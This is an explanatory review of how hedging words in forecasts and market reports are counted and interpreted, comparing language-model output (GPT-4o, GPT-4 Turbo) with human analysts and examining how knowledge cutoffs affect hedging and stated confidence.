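# Hedging Words in Forward-Looking Reports Written by Language Models and by People

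## What hedging words are and what can be measured about them

Hedges are words and phrases, such as "may", "possibly" and "appears", that weaken a writer's commitment to a statement. People who write about the future use them constantly. So do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now draft market commentaries, risk summaries and forecasts. Take an invented sentence from a market outlook, in three versions:

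- Inflation will fall below 3% next year.
- Inflation could fall below 3% next year.
- Inflation will likely fall below 3% next year.

If inflation stays at 3.4%, the flat version was wrong, but the "could" version was not. It would not have been wrong at 2% either, because "could", like "may" and "might", only leaves a possibility open. "Likely" makes a stronger claim, roughly that the event is more probable than not. One miss does not refute that claim, but anyone who collects a few dozen of the writer's "likely" forecasts can check how many came true. The same check does not work for "could", because even if only one in ten of those statements came true, the writer can still reply that each of them was possible.

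*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) traces the term "hedge" to the linguist George Lakoff's 1972 work and defines it as any expression that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second part of this definition means that a writer can be quite sure of a statement and still hedge it. Hyland argues that academics hedge for three reasons. Only the first, to state exactly what their evidence supports, has much to do with probability. The others are to protect themselves in case they turn out to be wrong and to leave readers room to disagree.

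Boosters, such as "clearly" and "certainly", do the opposite of hedges. Akbas and Hardman (2018) treat the two together, as ways of weakening or strengthening the force of a proposition. A probability word is a hedge or booster that indicates how likely something is, such as "unlikely", "likely" or "almost certain". Intelligence analysts call these "words of estimative probability", and some agencies have official scales that match them to percentages.

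### Where the future starts for a model

A forward-looking report is a document that assesses what will or could happen, such as a market outlook, an earnings forecast or an intelligence estimate. The future starts on the day of writing for a human author, but for a model without web search it starts at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If a model with a cutoff in mid-2026 writes an "outlook" for 2024, its training data probably covers what happened that year, in which case its hedges are weak evidence of how it handles the unknown.

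A model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a training data cutoff and a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", which marks the end of the period that the model knows well. Both are June 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives June 2026 for the company's newer models. For other models, the dates differ. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which they estimate from what a model demonstrably knows, and found that it often differs drastically from the reported cutoff.

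*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which their scores dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the paper attributes to OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops: its average score, out of a maximum of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Anyone who compares a model's hedging before and after its cutoff may therefore have to account for a period of almost two years in which the model has only partial knowledge of events.

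### Frequency, interpretation and accuracy

Researchers can measure how often hedges appear, what probability readers attach to them, and whether they match the outcomes or the model's own confidence. People often mistake one of these measurements for another, usually by treating frequent hedging as a sign of good judgement.

The easiest property of hedging to measure is its frequency. The hedge rate is the number of hedges divided by the length of the text, usually given per 100 words or per sentence. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 1.5 per 100. Electrical engineers used 8.2 per 1,000 and marketing scholars 20.0. Research articles also had almost three times as many hedges as textbooks in the same fields. Because hedge rates vary this much among human experts, a model's rate means little unless it is compared with the rate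 in human writing of the same kind.

Readers vary widely in how they interpret a hedge. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Even a single reader may take a hedge to mean a range of probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten crowdworkers per language for a lower and an upper bound on how likely a model seemed to consider its answer correct. For English phrases, which ranged from very unsure to very sure, the bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average.

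Measuring the accuracy of hedging words requires a record of outcomes. Verbal calibration is the match between a probability word and how often the statements it marks come true. Suppose a bank publishes 40 forecasts containing the word "likely" and 28 of them, or 70%, come true. If the bank's readers take "likely" to mean about 70%, the word is well calibrated. If they take it to mean 90%, the word overstates the probability. With only 40 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is wide, from about 55% to 82%. Even this interval is too narrow if the forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, as forecasts about one economy in one year often do.

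Faithful hedging is the match between a model's hedges and its own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Researchers estimate this confidence from, for instance, the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If a model had assigned a 95% probability to each of those 40 forecasts but written "likely", its wording would match the outcomes by luck but understate its confidence.

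If an editor adds "it seems that" to each of the 40 one-sentence forecasts, so that "inflation will likely fall" becomes "it seems that inflation will likely fall", the hedge rate doubles from one per sentence to two. The same 28 forecasts still come true, so calibration has not improved. It has got worse if the extra words make readers infer a 50% probability instead of 70%.

A writer can also improve the wording without adding hedges. Suppose a report uses "likely" for all 40 forecasts, but 20 rested on strong evidence and 19 of those came true, while the other 20 rested on weak evidence and 9 came true. "Very likely" for the strong group and "about as likely as not" for the weak one would fit the results (95% and 45%) much better. A program that counts the word "likely" would find 40 in both versions.

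In real models too, the number of hedge words is a weak guide to whether an answer is wrong. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, counted hedge words in answers from Llama 2, an older model family from Meta, and checked whether wrong answers contained more of them. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hedge counts averaged 0.53, while semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated tries, averaged 0.69. Hedge counts were more useful for detecting questions that have no answer, and picked out about half of them.

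A low hedge rate can still be informative if the error rate is also known. Ulmer and colleagues cite a *Columbia Journalism Review* test from March 2025, in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response was wrong, at least 59% of its responses were both wrong and unhedged.

### Counting with a word list

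The simplest way to count hedges is to fix a list of words and have a program search for them, as a J.P. Morgan study of market reports did. This method takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it exactly. The first difficulty is deciding which words to include.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of twelve hedging entries, among them "might", "perhaps" and "unclear". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which concerns medical notes, merges two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 104 of those terms were neutral and that 46, including "definitely" and "always", made a statement more certain, so 28% of the merged list does not weaken a statement. The list in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) includes "if", "would" and "clear".

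The sentence "If rates fall, borrowers would save approximately $40 a month" contains no hedges by the twelve-entry list, but "if" and "would" are hedges by the peer-review list. Under the counting rules of *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), "approximately" is also a hedge, as are "often" and "typically". Hedge rates from studies that use different lists are therefore not comparable, though comparing two models with the same list can still be sound.

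Many hedging words have other meanings too. In "shareholders may vote by post", "may" gives permission. In "by March the company could pay its suppliers again", "could" reports an ability. Annotators for *Quirk or Palmer* (2022), a dataset of modal verbs, marked "could" as ability 302 times and as permission 10 times, and "may" as permission 19 times. How often a count mistakes these other meanings for hedges depends on the genre. According to *MIST* (2022), "could" mostly expresses capability or feasibility in scientific text, but in one news corpus it mostly expresses possibility. Market outlooks seem closer to news, so counting "could" as a hedge probably causes fewer errors there. However, a program that ignores capital letters also counts every mention of the month of May.

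Hedges that span several words can be counted twice or missed. A program with both "could" and "potentially" on its list counts "could potentially" as two hedges, although a reader would take it as one. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) merges such phrases for that reason. A program can also miss "The jury is still out on a rate cut", which contains no word from the usual lists. When Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini phrase answers at four levels of confidence, 67.5% of the English expressions contained a term from Hyland's list of hedges. Some of the others were meant to sound sure, so they are not all misses, but a list drawn up from research articles evidently does not cover every hedge a model writes.

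Negation causes further errors. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* ignores a match when "not" or "never" is among the three words before it. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, compared a word list with a prompted language model on 32,625 sentences from interviews with four commentators on economics and geopolitics. The list flagged 547 sentences by the investor Ray Dalio as emphatic. The model classified 223 of them (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. One of the 223 contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", in which the word list had matched two boosters. Another contained "a certain body", where "certain" doesn't express confidence.

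Chen concludes more broadly that word lists can reverse a finding. By keyword count, Dalio's gloomier months were also the more emphatic ones, with a correlation of 0.85. With the model's labels, the correlation was only 0.21. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Chen's formula divides a month's total keyword count by the average length of one interview. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high as a month with one, for every category of word, which alone would make any two categories rise and fall together. The model's scores avoid this problem because they are shares of sentences. The 223 relabelled sentences are better evidence against the list, although no human coded them. Chen checked the model by running GPT-5.4 on ten samples of 100 sentences, but compared only the overall correlations, not whether the two models gave the same sentence the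 same label.

### Counting with a classifier

Instead of a list, researchers can use a classifier, a program that judges each word or sentence in its context. They can train one on examples that people have labelled, or prompt a general-purpose language model with a definition. A classifier can in principle distinguish hedges from uses of "may" for permission and "can" for ability, but this took time to achieve in practice. *Multilingual Modal Sense Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2016) notes that earlier classifiers did no better on "may", "can" and "could" than always guessing the most common meaning.

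Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, tested trained and prompted classifiers on transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on part of the transcripts. It found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of what it flagged was correct. GPT-4o, prompted with three worked examples, found 85%, but only 61% of what it flagged was correct. For every 100 real hedges, BERT would report about 106 and GPT-4o about 138. With a bare instruction and one example, GPT-4o would report about 165 and still miss some of the real ones. A prompted classifier can therefore inflate a hedge rate considerably.

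These figures probably do not apply to written reports from current models. More than half of the false alarms in a sample of GPT-4o's errors were fillers such as "uh", which do not appear in market outlooks, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Researchers should therefore check a classifier against human labels from the same kind of text before relying on its counts. The human labels also need checking. Two coders in the cartoon study agreed almost perfectly on a tenth of the transcripts, but when Paige and colleagues reviewed 100 cases where BERT disagreed with the human coding, they attributed 34 to mistakes by the human coders, mostly over "like", "just" and vague phrases such as "and stuff".

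## Market reports: hedging by period and by model

In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) at J.P. Morgan had language models write reports on stock indices and tracked how the number of hedges changed with the period each report covered. Their main question was whether models can write a usable market report from price data, and they cover hedging only in one paragraph and a set of plots in the appendix. GPT-4o seemed to hedge more as its knowledge ran out, as a cautious analyst would.

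### Prices, prompts and models

The researchers used daily closing prices of the S&P 500, the Nasdaq, the Dow Jones Industrial Average and Japan's Nikkei 225 from 2019 to 2024. They took one-year windows from each series, each starting a month after the last, so one report might cover July 2021 to July 2022 and the next August 2021 to August 2022. Five years of prices give about 49 windows per index.

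They also generated two artificial price series with geometric Brownian motion, a textbook model in which daily percentage changes are random, with a constant average and spread. One series is dated from 2019 to 2024 and the other from 2024 to 2029. These prices cannot have appeared in a language model's training data, although the data may cover other events from the earlier dates.

The models wrote three types of report. For the short type, they received only dates and closing prices. For the two longer types, they also received technical indicators, which are figures calculated from past prices, such as moving averages. They received the indicators as numbers for one of these types and as plots for the other.

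The prompt for the short report gives the model the role of financial analyst, names the index and requests one or two paragraphs that summarize "the overall performance and recent movements" and cover "key trends, volatility, and any notable price patterns". The prompts for the longer reports are nearly the same. None of the prompts requests a forecast, so the reports are summaries of the past, though a model may add an outlook unprompted. Most of their hedges probably concern the reasons for a price movement, as in "the decline was likely due to higher interest rates" (an invented example).

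The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.2, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemini. The paper's list of models gives no version number for Gemini. Phi-3's reports were so repetitive and inaccurate that the researchers left it out of later experiments. All of this describes models from 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists three versions, from May, August and November of that year, and gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

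Fons and colleagues counted hedges by searching the reports for words on a fixed list. The list has 36 entries, but only 35 are distinct because "could" appears twice. They range from common hedges, such as "might", "likely" and "potentially", to words that hardly ever occur in market reports, such as "perchance" and "unconfident". The list includes "seem" and "appears" but not "seems", "appear", "seemingly" or "suggests".

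The count also depends on how the program matches words. The paper's opening example is a short report on the S&P 500 from February 2020 to February 2021, which mentions "market uncertainty" and describes the recovery as "seemingly buoyed" by stimulus, loose monetary policy and optimism. A program that matches only whole words finds no hedges in this report. One that also matches parts of words finds two, "uncertain" in "uncertainty" and "seem" in "seemingly". Only "seemingly" is a real hedge, because "uncertainty" refers to the investors' doubts rather than the writer's. The researchers do not say which kind of matching they used.

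### The trend and its size

On the real indices, GPT-4o used more hedges when writing about later periods. Llama 3.2 showed this pattern to some extent, and Gemini did not. On the synthetic series, the researchers saw no clear trend for any model. They found similar results in the longer reports.

These findings describe lines on a plot. Fons and colleagues report no slope, confidence interval or significance test, so it is hard to compare GPT-4o's rise with the ordinary variation between reports. Each point for the real data averages only four indices. Three of the four track American shares, and many large companies belong to more than one of them, so the reports for a given window mostly describe the same market.

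The overlap between windows is a bigger problem. Neighbouring windows share eleven of their twelve months, and five years contain only five windows that do not overlap. An unusual month, such as March 2020, appears in about twelve consecutive windows. If GPT-4o hedged about that one month, its line would stay high for a year and look like a lasting change. The 49 points therefore contain far less information than 49 unrelated periods would.

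The overlap also makes it hard to see what happens at the cutoff. The researchers downloaded their prices on 16 October 2024, about a year after GPT-4o's cutoff. At most 13 windows can therefore include prices from after the cutoff, and at most one can start after it. The first window to cross the cutoff contains roughly eleven months that the training data may cover and one that it does not, the next contains ten and two, and so on. Even if GPT-4o switched abruptly to hedging about everything after 1 October 2023, the plot would rise gradually over about a year.

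If the rise started well before October 2023, the official cutoff cannot fully explain it. The model might have learned less about the months before the cutoff, which is plausible because published cutoff dates are unreliable and people keep writing about events for months after they happen. Or the rise might be unrelated to the cutoff.

### The knowledge cutoff as an explanation

Fons and colleagues favour the cutoff as the explanation. They suggest that GPT-4o becomes less certain as the reports approach and pass that date, and that it may be extrapolating or speculating about trends.

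An independent study gives good evidence that GPT-4o's knowledge of these markets ends around then. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested the August 2024 version on three of the same four indices, leaving out the Nikkei. They asked it for the closing value on each trading day without supplying any prices. For days through September 2023, the model always gave a figure, and its error averaged 0.5% to 1.8%, depending on the index. For days from October 2023 to February 2025, it gave no figure 17% to 23% of the time, and its error averaged 13% to 20%.

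In the J.P. Morgan study, however, the prices were in the prompt, so GPT-4o did not need to recall them. It lacked only the news from after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested this, by giving the model sets of front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asking for the date. It gave the right month and year for 90% of the sets from before the cutoff and 21% of those from after it. A model that cannot date a month's headlines probably cannot explain why share prices fell that month either.

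Another of their tests, which supplied the closing values of the two previous days, is closer to the J.P. Morgan set-up. GPT-4o's average error after the cutoff was below 1% on all three indices, but it gave no figure for 6% to 16% of the days, whereas before the cutoff it had answered every time. Some of these gaps may be missing data, which the test counted together with refusals. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o declines to answer more often for days after its cutoff, even when given recent prices.

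The J.P. Morgan study also used GPT-4o to grade each report from 1 to 5 for consistency with the price data. For short reports, the grades for reports by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell after the cutoff and those for Gemini's did not, which resembles the pattern in hedging. The two OpenAI models may have relied partly on memory even though the prices were in the prompt. This evidence is weak, because GPT-4o had the same gap in its knowledge when it was grading, and its consistency grades agreed only loosely with those of human experts (a rank correlation of 0.33).

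### Dates alone

GPT-4o might hedge more whenever it is given a recent date, regardless of the prices or what it learned about them in training. The synthetic series from 2019 to 2024 helps test this because, like the real indices, it has dates on both sides of the cutoff. If recent dates alone caused more hedging, it should have risen in the synthetic series too, but the researchers saw no clear trend.

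This makes dates alone an unlikely explanation, but the check is weaker than it seems. Only one synthetic series covered that period, compared with four real indices, so its line is probably noisier and could hide a modest rise. The index was also fictitious (a sample report calls it the "GMI Index"), and dates may affect a model's output less when its training data contains nothing about the index.

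The series from 2024 to 2029 is less informative. It falls entirely after GPT-4o's cutoff, so it could not show a rise at the cutoff even if dates strongly affected hedging. A better test would be whether GPT-4o used more hedges on average for 2024 to 2029 than for 2019 to 2024, but the paper discusses only the trend within each series.

### Market events

The markets themselves may have become harder to explain. Many of the early windows include the crash of early 2020, which had an obvious cause. In 2022, inflation, rising interest rates and the war in Ukraine all affected share prices at once, and a careful writer might well hedge about which mattered most. GPT-4o could have hedged more about the later windows for this reason even if it had known everything about them.

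The synthetic data cannot rule this out. Geometric Brownian motion has constant average growth and volatility, so it contains no equivalent of a pandemic or a change in interest-rate policy. The synthetic series therefore differ from the real ones both in having no news for the model to draw on and in having no shifts in market behavior. Either difference could explain the absence of a trend on the synthetic series.

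Gemini is better evidence because it received the same real prices as GPT-4o. It did not hedge more over time, so difficult markets do not make every model hedge more. If Gemini's cutoff also fell within the period, then a cutoff does not make every model hedge more either. Readers cannot tell whether the cutoff fell within the period without knowing which version of Gemini was used.

The study has no human reports to compare with GPT-4o's. If professional analysts had also hedged more about 2022 and 2023 than about 2020, market events would be a strong candidate for the cause, and if their hedging had stayed level, the cutoff would look more likely. Without that comparison, the study also cannot show whether GPT-4o hedged too much or too little in any of the windows.

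### A change in the kind of statement

GPT-4o may also have changed the kinds of sentences it wrote. Fons and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide the reports into three kinds of segments: direct references, which cite the price data; financial interpretations, which draw conclusions from it; and external knowledge, which covers anything from outside the data, such as the pandemic or Federal Reserve policy. In GPT-4o's reports, the share of external knowledge fell markedly near and after the cutoff, while the shares of the other two rose.

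This could raise the number of hedges in two ways. First, GPT-4o might replace facts with guesses, writing "the pandemic caused a sharp fall" about 2020 but "the fall may reflect investors' concerns about growth" about early 2024. The extra hedge would then result from missing knowledge, which would support the paper's explanation. Second, GPT-4o might fill the gap with remarks such as "momentum could be weakening", which it hedges equally often whatever the year. The number of hedges would then rise because there are more remarks of a kind that usually contains hedges, although the model is no less certain about any particular kind of statement.

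A rough calculation shows that the effect could be large enough to matter. GPT-4o's short reports averaged 226.6 words and its segments about 12 words, so each report had about 19 segments. On average, about two of these (11%) were external knowledge. If GPT-4o replaced two unhedged statements of this kind with two that each contained one hedge, the hedge rate would rise by 0.9 per 100 words, more than half the total rate Hyland found in research articles.

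The synthetic series also fit this account. Only 5% of the segments in GPT-4o's short reports on those series were external knowledge, so those reports had fewer such statements to lose. The differences between models partly fit as well. Gemini, whose hedging did not rise, had a smaller share of external knowledge than GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 in all three types of report on real indices, but with only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

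All of these shares depend on GPT-4o's labels, which were poor for external knowledge. One expert checked 787 segments from 52 reports. GPT-4o had labelled 57 of them as external knowledge, and the expert agreed with 17 of those labels (30%). The expert also found 20 segments of external knowledge that GPT-4o had labelled as something else. The paper's results table gives external knowledge an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80, but the counts in the same table give 0.36. The scores for external knowledge and financial interpretation were apparently swapped.

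Random labelling mistakes would make a real fall in external knowledge look smaller but would not create one, so the decline is probably not just a result of bad labels. However, the same model did both the writing and the labelling. It may have been worse at recognizing outside events that it had never read about, and its mistakes would then also have changed at the cutoff.

The researchers had both the segment labels and the hedge counts, but they do not report hedges separately for each kind of segment before and after the cutoff. If that breakdown showed that GPT-4o hedged more within both its financial interpretations and its external knowledge, a change in the mix of segments could not fully explain the difference.

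A loss of knowledge seems the most likely cause of the rise in GPT-4o's hedging, perhaps because the model replaced known events with guesses. Market events remain a serious alternative explanation, because the study does not separate the year in which something happened from how much GPT-4o knew about it.

### Length and the month of May

The plots show the average number of hedges per report, not per word. This makes comparisons between models misleading, because their reports differ in length. GPT-4o's short reports averaged 226.6 words and Gemini's averaged 150.1, so if both models hedged at the same rate per word, GPT-4o's line would be about 50% higher.

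The choice between words and sentences also matters. The following table assumes three hedges, a number chosen only for illustration, in a short report of average length. The lengths come from the study.

| Model | Words per report | Words per sentence | Hedges per 100 words | Hedges per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 226.6 | 27.6 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 216.5 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
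| Gemini | 150.1 | 24.7 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

Llama 3.2 hedges slightly more than GPT-4o per 100 words but clearly less per sentence, because its sentences are shorter. In its longer reports with numerical indicators, sentences averaged 11.3 words, compared with 27.2 for GPT-4o.

Length is less of a problem for the trend within one model. It would distort GPT-4o's rise only if the model's reports became longer or shorter in later windows. For instance, if the reports on 2023 and 2024 were 20% longer than those on 2019 and 2020, they would contain 20% more hedges at the same rate. Fons and colleagues give only the average length over all windows, so a change in length remains possible.

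*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the 2021 failure to forecast inflation, uses a simple correction for length. It scores the written justifications for forecasts by subtracting the number of certainty words from the number of hedges, dividing by the number of words and multiplying by 1,000. A report with three hedges and one certainty word would score 8.8 at GPT-4o's average length and 13.3 at Gemini's. Even if the J.P. Morgan counts were corrected in the same way, they would not be comparable with the study's scores, because only seven of the 21 hedging terms in *Who Saw It Coming?* are also on the J.P. Morgan list. The other 14 include "if", "but" and "however".

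The J.P. Morgan list also includes "may", and it is unclear from the paper whether the program counted the month too. If so, the error would raise the counts of any model that often gives dates, which could affect the comparison between models. It is less likely to have produced a rise over several years, because every one-year window includes May, or parts of it, and a memorable peak or low in one particular May stays in the data for only about a year. These false hedges should therefore cause temporary bumps in the line, but they could still have added to a rise near the end if the models mentioned May 2023 or May 2024 unusually often.

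### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the hedge count on newer models. Two studies from 2026 include human-written reports, which Fons and colleagues lacked, but neither measures hedging.

In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) collected 100 analyst reports on the NASDAQ-100 index and had GPT-4o mini write 100 reports on the same weeks. They also had OpenAI's o3, a model built for longer reasoning, write five. The models received a price forecast for the following week and had to explain it, so these reports look forward in a way that the J.P. Morgan ones do not.

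The researchers compared the reports for readability, internal contradictions and persuasiveness. A language model judge preferred the analyst's report in 70% of the comparisons with GPT-4o mini and in none with o3. o3 wrote only five reports, too few for a firm conclusion, but the large difference is a reason not to assume that newer models hedge as GPT-4o did.

Anyone with access to these texts could count the hedges in them and compare the results with a human baseline for the same index and weeks. The comparison would need careful interpretation because the prompts included sample reports to set the tone, and the models may have reproduced the analysts' use of words like "could" and "likely".

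*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), also from J.P. Morgan's AI researchers, compared 100 professional reports on individual companies with reports by research agents, which are systems that search the web and write up what they find. The agents used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a model from Perplexity. The grade for analytical depth depends partly on whether a report deals with uncertainty and alternative scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 4, the analysts at one of the two firms averaged 3.73 and the agents averaged between 2.40 and 3.00. This grade does not measure hedging, since a report can give probabilities for three scenarios without using the word "may", and a shallow report can use it often.

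Repeating the J.P. Morgan study directly would take little effort, since its appendix contains the prompts and the word list. It could also show whether GPT-4o's rise in hedging came from its training cutoff or from market events. A model with a cutoff in June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, has training data for the whole of 2019 to 2024. This newer model should show a rise for the same windows if the markets of 2022 and 2023 were simply harder to explain, but not if GPT-4o's rise came from missing knowledge. The researchers could run GPT-4o again for comparison if it is still available to developers. OpenAI left developer access unchanged when it announced the model's withdrawal from ChatGPT.

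Telling the newer model to ignore everything after a certain date would not adequately replace a real cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore all information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. It answered correctly about 98% of the time for quarters both before and after 2010. Removing the name of the index and the dates might not work either, because in the same study GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymized earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

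The training cutoff may matter much less for research agents. They can search for the reasons behind last month's fall in the Nikkei instead of guessing, so their hedging may depend more on what they find than on when their training data ends.

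## Earnings forecasts: analysts' wording and a model's stated confidence

An earnings forecast is a number, usually a company's profit per share for a coming year, and the company later publishes the actual figure. Readers can therefore compare forecasters' wording and confidence with the results, which they could not do with GPT-4o's market summaries because those mostly looked back. But people who write about earnings also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt, including legal ones in the case of companies.

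### Why companies hedge

Shareholders may sue a US company that publishes a profit forecast and then misses it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 offers a "safe harbor" from such suits. A company qualifies if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about "important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially". Warnings that would suit any business are not supposed to be enough. The company also has a defence if the shareholders cannot prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

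This gives lawyers a good reason to fill company documents with "may" and "could". A warning such as "a shortage of chips could reduce our sales" (an invented example) protects the company whether the chance of a shortage is 2% or 60%.

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), also called blank-cheque companies, raise money first and look for a business to buy afterwards. In their share-offering documents from 2003 to 2019, "may" made up about 53% of all uncertainty words. The 1995 Act cannot be the whole explanation, because its safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings. US rules also require companies to describe their main risks when they sell shares, and a company with no business yet has little else to describe.

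Training data for language models probably includes a great deal of this prose, so a model that drafts a company outlook may reproduce the hedges as a convention of the genre. The Act does not give independent analysts the same protection, so their hedges are more likely to reflect what they know.

### Analysts' words and their numbers

Brokerage analysts give their opinion of a company twice in each report, once as a number and once in prose. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, tested whether the prose contains information that the number lacks. They collected 241,045 reports on S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2012, before language models could have helped write them.

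FinBERT, a small language model adapted to financial text, labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. A report's tone is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of sentences. Reports averaged 48 sentences and a tone of 0.14. A report of that length with 15 positive and 8 negative sentences would score about 0.15.

Analysts' earnings forecasts tended to be too low when they wrote more cheerfully and too high when they wrote more gloomily. Tone would not predict these errors if analysts put everything they knew into their forecasts. An increase in tone of one standard deviation lowered the expected error (forecast minus actual earnings) by 6% of the error's standard deviation. For a company with a $50 share price, that is about 6 cents of earnings per share.

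This estimate mixes differences between analysts with differences between their reports. When Xiao and Zang compared only reports by the same analyst on the same company, the effect shrank to less than 2 cents. It was still statistically significant, but a reader could not have improved any single forecast much by studying its tone.

The researchers also counted hedges and found that about 38% of sentences, or 18 in an average report, contained at least one word or phrase from their list. The list is broad, since it includes "believe", "some" and "many" as well as "may" and "probably". To check the list, they found 6,762 sentences in which analysts openly called their information vague, hard to value or the like, and 65% of these contained a word from it.

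Xiao and Zang then divided each analyst's reports into a more hedged and a less hedged group. In the more hedged group, the same change in tone predicted an error of about 3 cents on a $50 share. In the less hedged group, it predicted less than 1 cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xiao and Zang say the more hedged reports had "almost triple" the predictive power, but their coefficients give a ratio of nearly four. Neither ratio is reliable, because the smaller effect may be zero. They also divided the reports by the share of sentences without a dollar or percent sign, and the effect was twice as large in the group with more such sentences.

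Their explanation is that analysts often know something useful but cannot turn it into a number. One analyst wrote of a new Pfizer drug that "we believe that tofacitinib's profile sets it up to be a blockbuster". This is good news, but it is hard to estimate how many cents per share it will add to earnings. The analyst can put it into words now and adjust the forecast when sales figures arrive.

Analysts' later forecast revisions fit this account. Those who wrote optimistically tended to raise their forecasts afterwards, and the link was three times as strong for forecasts made 9 to 12 months ahead as for those made 3 to 6 months ahead. It was also stronger for companies with volatile share prices.

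Another possible, less innocent explanation is that analysts deliberately keep a forecast low so that the company can beat it, but let their optimism show in the text. Xiao and Zang, however, assume that analysts want to inform their large clients honestly, and it is not obvious why deliberately low forecasts would come with more hedges.

The study is good evidence that human hedges can convey real information, but it does not measure verbal calibration. Xiao and Zang looked at whether forecasts were too high or too low, not at whether hedged forecasts missed by more or how often statements with "likely" came true.

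### GPT-4 Turbo as an earnings analyst

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had a language model do the analysts' job. The main model in their 2025 revision is still GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. They used 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies, covering the four quarters before and the four after the model's published knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2023.

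The model received the text of each release and ten financial statements. It picked the three sentences and three financial measures that seemed most useful, then forecast earnings per share for the next fiscal year. The prompts were in plain language, as an amateur investor might write them. The researchers compared its forecasts with those of professional analysts for the same companies and years.

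The table gives errors as a percentage of the share price. The analysts' figures are approximate because each is GPT-4 Turbo's average error minus the average gap between the model and the analysts.

| | Releases before the cutoff | Releases after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, average error | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Analysts, average error | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, median error | 2.5% | 2.4% |

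GPT-4 Turbo's average error was almost twice the analysts', although its forecast was closer than theirs on about a quarter of the releases. When asked only whether earnings would rise or fall, it was right 47.7% of the time, while the analysts were right 71.1% of the time.

The analysts also serve as a control group because they have no knowledge cutoff. Their average error rose by about half as much as GPT-4 Turbo's, so earnings in the later period were probably harder for anyone to predict. In regressions that account for industry and other differences, subtracting the analysts' errors leaves only about a third of the model's deterioration. The median error did not rise, so the higher average came from a minority of very large misses.

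### A confidence score that stayed level

GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each forecast. The average was 0.685 and the median 0.70. The score hardly changed after the cutoff. The estimated difference was 0.001 or less in either direction in all three of the researchers' regressions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a fall of much more than 0.01.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model had limited awareness that its knowledge was outdated. The result reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, partly because the forecasts were for the next fiscal year. For a release from August 2022, that usually means 2023, and companies did not report their 2023 earnings until early 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's training data therefore did not include the outcomes for releases on either side of its cutoff. The data may have included some later news about the companies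 in the earlier group, such as their next quarterly results, but this advantage faded as the release dates approached April 2023.

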